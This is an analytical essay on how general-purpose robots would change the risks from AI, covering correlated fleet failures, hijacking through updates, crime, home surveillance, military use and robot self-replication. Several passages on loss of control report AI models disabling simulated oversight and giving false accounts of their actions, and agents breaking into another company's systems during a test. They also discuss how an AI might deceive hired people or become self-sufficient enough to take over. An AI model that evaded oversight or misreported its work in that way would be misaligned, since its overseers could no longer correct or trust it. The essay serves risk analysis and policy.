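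A robot without a network connection can't be attacked remotely, but many VLAs run on computers outside the robot. A scene check also needs computing power, though it may not need a data centre. In HazardArena, a model with about 7 billion parameters caught 87% of hazards and wrongly stopped 15% of safe tasks, compared with 83% and 14% for the model with 32 billion.

An offline robot can't call a remote expert for help or receive a fix for a newly discovered flaw. A compromise would be to run the balance control, force limits, stop function and scene check on the robot itself, and connect it only for updates and help the owner requests. If the connection failed mid-task, the robot could then still put down what it was holding and stop safely.

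## How robotic limbs would change the risks from AI

A language model can explain how to replace a fuse, but a person has to replace it. The argument that robots would make AI more dangerous starts from this dependence on people. It has four premises:

1. AI systems that act only through computers need people for most physical work.
2. This need limits the harm such systems can do, because people can notice a harmful plan and refuse to help.
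3. General-purpose robots would remove the need.
4. If many robots run the same model, one fault or one intruder could affect them all.

The essay *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* argues for the first three. It says that physical harm now mostly requires human help and that the most dangerous acts need several people to agree, but that cheap, strong and dexterous robots would change this.

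### What AI systems need people for

AI systems depend on people even to keep running. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people operate power plants, replace broken parts and make chips, which last about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge of chip-making isn't written down, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship.

Robots have barely begun to take over physical work of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, listed household work among the tasks that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot do. Figure's robots have since completed 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes, so this entry is partly out of date. But Figure had trained its robots for those chores, and repairing a transformer is much harder than making a bed. The first premise still holds, though less firmly than a year ago.

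### When people refuse

Suppose a harmful act needs k people, and each of them independently refuses or raises the alarm with probability q. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 30% and the act needs ten people, the chance that nobody objects is about 3%. But if each person sees only a harmless-looking part of the plan, q might be 2%, and that chance rises to 82%. Human involvement is therefore a strong check only when people can recognise that the act is wrong, so robots would matter most for acts of that kind.

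A robot can refuse too, as π0 did on nearly all harmful tasks after refusal training. However, ten robots running the same policy do not decide independently. Suppose the policy refuses a certain kind of order 30% of the time, as would each of ten people deciding independently. The chance that nobody refuses is about 3% for the people, but 70% for the robots if they all respond in the same way. Replacing people with copies of one model could therefore remove most of the protection that comes from needing several participants, even if each copy is as likely to refuse as a person.

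### Physical work without robots

Software can affect the physical world without robots. Gig workers are already paid to close robotaxi doors, and an AI system that can send messages and payments could hire people in much the same way. It could also deceive them. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing AI that explained its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend.

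An AI system could also do harm through machines it is connected to. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: how critical the systems around it are, what it has access to, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system with permission to operate part of a power grid could cause a blackout without a robot.

These points weaken the second premise considerably, but robots would still matter. A hired person costs money, works at human speed and may become suspicious or talk to others. A connected machine can usually do only what it was built for, so control of a heating system doesn't help anyone move a box. Robots with hands would let an AI do physical jobs that no connected machine does and that people would refuse, find suspicious or charge too much for. There seems to be no good estimate of how many such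 jobs there are, and much of the disagreement about the risk depends on that number.

Taking control of a car through a built-in driving system is also simpler than using a humanoid to drive it. Somebody who wanted to misuse 1,000 self-driving cars would need access to the system that manages them. To do the same with ordinary cars, they would need 1,000 robots, and no robot has yet shown that it can get into an ordinary car and drive it in traffic. Robot drivers would add the ability to use older cars without electronic controls and to act outside the car after getting out. Driving ability should therefore count for little in estimates of the risk from humanoids, except as a sign that they are becoming more general.

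### How many robots, and at what price

Most robots in use today are of little help to anyone who needs a general-purpose body. Mauldin Economics' *The robotics revolution is here and it’s just getting started*, a 2025 investor newsletter, reports more than 4.3 million robots in factories and warehouses, but describes them as brilliant at one task and useless at everything else. Humanoids that can do varied work are still at the stage of trials and first orders.

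Many businesses can already afford these robots. If NEO, the $20,000 home robot from 1X, lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year, its purchase price would come to about $3.30 an hour, excluding electricity, repairs and human supervision. That is low enough that reliability matters more than price, since a robot that fails at many of its chores is worth much less per hour than a person. If robots became reliable at this price, employers in rich countries would have a strong reason to buy them in large numbers.

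Production could also grow quickly from a low base. A manufacturer that made 10,000 robots in its first year and doubled its output every year would make about 10 million a year after a decade. Few products sustain such growth, though, and a shortage of motors or weak demand could end it much earlier.

In *Embodied AI*, an analysis of risks and policy, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note that robots' short battery life, limited onboard computing and limited range of motion currently reduce the risk and give designers more time to make robots safe. They add that designers could have less time if AI systems begin to design and test new hardware.

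A single robot is also fairly easy to stop. Its battery runs out within hours, and people can walk away from it unless they are ill in bed. Its slowness offers less protection against harms such as spying than against physical attack, because a robot that takes ten minutes to cross a house can still watch and listen to the people inside.

### One model in many bodies

When robots fail independently, their owners can deal with the failures one at a time. Suppose 100,000 robots each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous error on any day. On average, one robot would fail each day, which emergency services could handle. If instead a shared fault had the same daily chance of making every robot fail at once, the average would still be one failure a day. But all 100,000 robots would fail together, about once every 274 years on average, and emergency services could not handle that many failures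 at once.

Real fleets would lie somewhere in between. Releasing each update to 1% of the robots first would limit the damage from many faults to 1,000 robots, but it would not help against an intruder who waits until every robot has the same weakness.

In the RAND Corporation paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from obeying an adversary. They count self-driving cars and drones as robots, and many of their examples involve robots without hands. In their worst scenario, hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach together, directly endangering about a million people and disrupting a third of American container shipping capacity.

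To reduce this risk, Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots could receive updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and that a ban could cover wireless signals from any source except authorised controllers. A full ban on wireless reception would disable robots whose models run on outside computers. An intruder who took over those computers could seize the whole fleet, but the operator could also use them to stop it. Robots that run entirely on their own hardware are harder to attack all at once, but also harder to recall.

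### What each ability adds

Driving, phone use and handling objects affect different risks:

| Risk | Driving | Phone use | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at scale | Fewer but more severe accidents | Wrong payments and messages | Frequent contact with people, heat and blades |
| Crime | Travel without a person in the car | Access to accounts and approvals | Theft, damage and assault |
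| Surveillance at home | A record of journeys | Sight of private messages | Access to drawers and letters |
| Military or police power | Use of existing vehicles | Little | Searches, arrests and repairs |
| Loss of human control | Travel between sites | Passing checks meant for people | Maintenance of power and computing equipment |
| Robots that build robots | Moving parts and materials | Ordering parts | Assembly, mining and repair |

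Handling objects adds the most in nearly every row, because connected machines mostly lack this ability. Phone use mainly helps a robot get permission, since people use phones to prove their identity and approve what others do.

### Accidents at scale

In a large fleet, even very rare errors would hurt people every day. Suppose a million home robots each do 20 chores a day, and one chore in 10 million seriously injures somebody. The robots would cause two serious injuries a day, or about 730 a year. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how often people would have injured themselves doing the same chores, for example by falling off a ladder.

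Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require safety tests and certification before robots go on public sale. Such tests could catch common faults but not an error this rare. A developer would need about 30 million chores without a serious injury to show, by the rule of three, that the injury rate is below one in 10 million chores. A trial with 1,000 robots would take about four years to do that many, while the full fleet would take a day and a half.

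The most informative evidence would therefore arrive only after most of the robots had been sold. A regulator could let a fleet grow in stages, basing each increase on the injury record so far. This would require reliable reporting after sale, which Perlo and colleagues say is one of the main things missing from current rules.

They also cite reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The robots weren't necessarily less safe than older machines, because injuries can also rise when people work faster or closer to any machine.

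### Crime

A criminal might use a robot to lower the risk of being injured or recognised. Vermeer and colleagues divide the threat by who is behind it. An individual might stalk or extort someone, an organised group could carry out a series of assaults, and a hostile state might run a continuing campaign of violence. These are projections, not recorded cases.

A humanoid robot would be a poor tool for most crimes. Phone scams don't require a body, drones are cheaper and faster, and a walking robot is conspicuous. The more serious possibility is that a criminal takes over a robot already inside someone's home, where it doesn't have to break in and nobody finds its presence odd.

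The United States requires drones to broadcast their identity and location, and Perlo and colleagues suggest similar requirements for robots. This would help police trace a robot that its owner had misused. If the robot had been hijacked, the identifier would lead to an owner who was a victim, but police would also know which robot's records to examine.

#### When a robot touches a phone

An unlocked phone may be unable to distinguish a robot's touch from its owner's. A robot that misunderstands an instruction could therefore approve a payment that the bank would record as the owner's.

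Banks and phone makers can ask for a fingerprint, a face scan or a code before important actions. A code protects less well against a home robot, whose cameras may have seen the owner type it. Requiring a fingerprint every time would exclude some of the people who would benefit most from the robot, such as an owner who can't move their hands and relies on it to press the buttons. It might be better to give the robot its own account, with a spending limit and permissions that the owner can withdraw. The bank would then know when the robot had acted, without having to infer it from how the screen was touched.

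### Surveillance in homes

A home robot can collect far more data than a fixed camera or a smart speaker, because it moves between rooms and has many sensors. Perlo and colleagues warn that it could observe people's habits and preferences, and that its recordings could help train later models without the informed consent of everyone recorded. They also cite research in which commercial robots disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts.

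Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep such recordings, because they are the varied data that robot makers say they lack. A million home robots each recording ten hours a day would produce 10 million hours a day, more than 200 times what people upload to Figure's collection of everyday videos. Visitors, children and cleaners would appear in the recordings without having consented.

European data protection law already requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting such data and to keep it secure. Perlo and colleagues point out that the law is harder to apply to a robot that moves through shared spaces, where people may not know who controls its sensors or how to opt out.

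Safety and privacy also conflict. Perlo and colleagues propose that every robot carry a "black box" so that investigators can review its sensor input from the minutes before an accident, but they acknowledge that intruders could target these recordings. Storing only the last few minutes, encrypted and on the robot, would give investigators most of what they need while greatly limiting what an intruder could learn.

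### Military and police power

A ruler who wants to use force against the public needs soldiers and police officers who will obey. Their ability to refuse limits what the ruler can do, and a robot force could remove that limit. Perlo and colleagues leave most military uses out of their analysis, but they warn that robots could make physical threats and carry out surveillance for an authoritarian government, or even assist in a coup. They also expect employers who own robots to depend less on workers, who would then have less influence when they withhold their labour.

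Some of this doesn't require general-purpose hands, since armed drones can already threaten people and fixed cameras can watch a street. Hands matter for searching homes, detaining people and maintaining equipment. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* considers the extreme case, an autonomous army that maintains itself and needs no human cooperation. Today's robots are nowhere near this, and human mechanics could still refuse to work for an army that depended on them.

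A law could restore some of the lost protection by requiring several officials from different institutions to authorise the deployment of a robot police force, each with a separate code. It would have to require the same authorisation for software updates, because whoever controls the updates could use them to remove the need for the codes.

The risks also depend on who controls the production of robots. Vermeer and colleagues worry that China, where many of the leading humanoid makers are based, could use exported robots for espionage or sabotage. Other countries would have similar reasons to worry about robots from the United States. Davidson and MacAskill, who study the effects of advanced AI at Forethought, discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in expanding robot industry, and whether one country could outgrow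 all the others combined.

### Loss of human control

An AI system escapes human control when nobody can reliably correct it or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues explain that this would require the necessary abilities and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and given false accounts of what they did. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of escaping control. They reached this conclusion before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without authorisation during a test.

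Robots would mostly affect how long an uncontrolled AI system could last. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explains that such a population would include mines, factories, chip plants and the robots to operate them. According to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, Cotra argues that no AI takeover could last without self-sufficiency, because a system that harmed the people who maintain it would undermine its own survival.

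#### Objections to the argument from dependence

AI Impacts considers several ways around this dependence. An AI system might work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, but it would be risking its future if it relied on skills it hadn't tested. Testing them would mean running real power plants and chip factories, which people would notice much more easily than a hidden goal. Robots with perfect hands would help but wouldn't be enough, because most people have such hands and still can't make a chip.

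The system might instead persuade or force people to keep working for it. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because many people in many countries would have to cooperate. But they might cooperate without knowing it. Power-plant workers, for example, would keep supplying the system with electricity along with everyone else unless they had a reason to stop. Dependence on people is a real limit on a system whose goal is to eliminate them, but it is a much weaker limit if the goal is to influence them.

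It also offers little protection from a system that doesn't plan for its own survival. AI Impacts accepts this and compares such a case to murder-suicide. The system could cause a catastrophe within a week, even if its power supply failed the week after.

#### How far away self-sufficiency is

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within 5 to 10 years. According to PulseAugur's short debate summary, *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, Timothy B. Lee thinks it could take 50 years or longer, because robotics and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected.

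The evidence on robots so far partly supports each of them. Robot policies have improved a great deal since 2025, which favours Cotra. However, they are least reliable at unfamiliar tasks, and maintaining an industrial economy involves an enormous number of those. Waymo took more than a decade to go from its first road tests to a public driverless service, and driving is only one task. The main question is whether AI systems can speed up the learning of physical skills as much as they have sped up programming.

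Even sceptics treat maintenance as an important condition for AI to threaten human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that wiping out humanity wouldn't be easy. According to a summary in The Sociable, RAND researchers found that an AI would need the objective, a connection to key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. General-purpose robots would help most with the last requirement, but they wouldn't give an AI the objective.

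### Robots that build robots

Robots that can make more robots could expand the workforce without waiting for people to be born and trained. Davidson and MacAskill call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human labour, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss the possibility that the physical economy could eventually double every week, and how natural resources would limit growth.

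A simple model shows how demanding weekly doubling would be. If a robot works H hours a year and making another robot takes h hours of robot labour, the doubling time in years is about

T = 0.69 × h / H

The labour h has to include the new robot's share of mining, chip-making and factory construction. If h is 3,000 hours and each robot works 6,000 hours a year, the number of robots doubles in about 18 weeks. For the number to double every week, h would have to fall to about 170 hours. The model leaves out wear, transport and the time needed to build a factory, all of which slow growth.

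Human labour would remain a bottleneck for as long as any of it was necessary. If people have to supply a share s of all the work, and the number of human workers stays the same, total work can grow to at most

1 / s

times what those people could do alone. Automating 95% of the work allows a twentyfold increase, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold increase. Only complete automation removes this limit. The last few jobs that robots can't do, such as repairing an unusual fault, would therefore matter more for explosive growth than the many that they can.

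People would also keep the power to stop production as long as they did those jobs. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the law should allow robots to build other robots, and note that no policy yet addresses this. A complete ban would be hard to define, since robot arms already assemble machines under human direction. A rule that people must approve each expansion of a robot factory would be easier to apply and would leave the most important decision to people.

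### Care, disability and dangerous work

The main argument for building general-purpose robots despite these risks is that too few people can or want to do certain jobs. GESDA's *Robotics and embodied intelligence* reports that supporters justify the investment by citing ageing populations and shrinking workforces. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to fill jobs in farming and manufacturing as the number of working-age people falls, and note that some robots are already used in homes for the elderly.

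Disabled people could gain the most from robots that can drive, use phones and handle objects. Someone who can't hold a phone could ask a robot to use it for them, and the same robot could bring a drink, open a door or pick something up from the floor. A self-driving car would usually serve them better than a robot driver, but they might still need help getting into it.

Safety limits can also stop a care robot from doing its job. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the movement and grip strength of elder-care robots so that they don't pinch people while lifting them. But holding up a 70 kg adult takes nearly 700 newtons, more than the peak force in any of the G1 collision tests. A care robot has to be strong enough to injure the person it lifts, so its safety depends on spreading the force over padded surfaces and controlling it well. People in care could also lose company if relatives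 visit less because a robot is there. Perlo and colleagues warn that people may become emotionally dependent on robots and suffer when an update changes the robot.

Robots offer the clearest benefit in dangerous work. A robot that enters a damaged nuclear plant spares a person a dose of radiation, and there are few bystanders it could hurt. It can also work slowly under an operator's control, so many of the benefits in dangerous work don't require the full autonomy that creates the greatest risks.

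Vermeer and colleagues judge that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts. To get the benefits with less risk, they recommend specialised robots with only the abilities their work requires, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner, for example, can do little harm. This advice conflicts with the economic argument for humanoids, which is that one robot can do many jobs. Manufacturers are therefore unlikely to follow the advice without rules or customer demand.

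### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold is a measurable level of ability or use that triggers a response agreed in advance. Bengio and colleagues caution that it is hard to decide when an AI model has become dangerous enough to justify mandatory measures, and that abilities may combine in ways researchers don't yet understand.

Vermeer and colleagues focus on robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable model. They suggest that such robots might need careful regulation or even a ban in some sensitive places. They concede that there are few, if any, ways to restrict these combinations without economic cost. The onboard computing criterion may miss some dangerous robots, because a robot with a fast network connection can use an equally capable model running elsewhere.

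The arguments above suggest some further things to measure:

- **The cost of an hour of unsupervised work.** If it falls below local wages for many kinds of work, the number of robots could rise quickly, and regulators should have reporting rules ready before then.
- **Success at unfamiliar repairs.** Evaluators could give a robot faulty pumps, power supplies and other robots that its developer hasn't seen. A high success rate would be a more direct sign of approaching self-sufficiency than driving or using a phone.
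- **The share of human labour in making a robot.** This should include the suppliers as well as the final factory. A fall from 20% to 5% would raise the limit on growth from five times the human workforce's output to twenty times.
- **The largest number of robots that one account or update can control.** Regulators could require staged updates and an independent means of stopping the robots once a fleet passes a certain size.

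Companies would have to report much of this, and some would prefer not to. Evaluators could buy the robots and test how well they make repairs, without relying on the companies. Governments could track fleet sizes by registering robots, as they do with cars.

The measurements also need funding. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* reports that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion for AI models that control robots, while dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". The organisation behind this white paper is asking for donations, and its comparison leaves out safety work that robot developers fund themselves. Even so, independent evaluators would need only a small fraction of what companies have raised. For example, 100 robots for repair tests, at $20,000 each, would cost $2 million, or about 0.01% of that sum.
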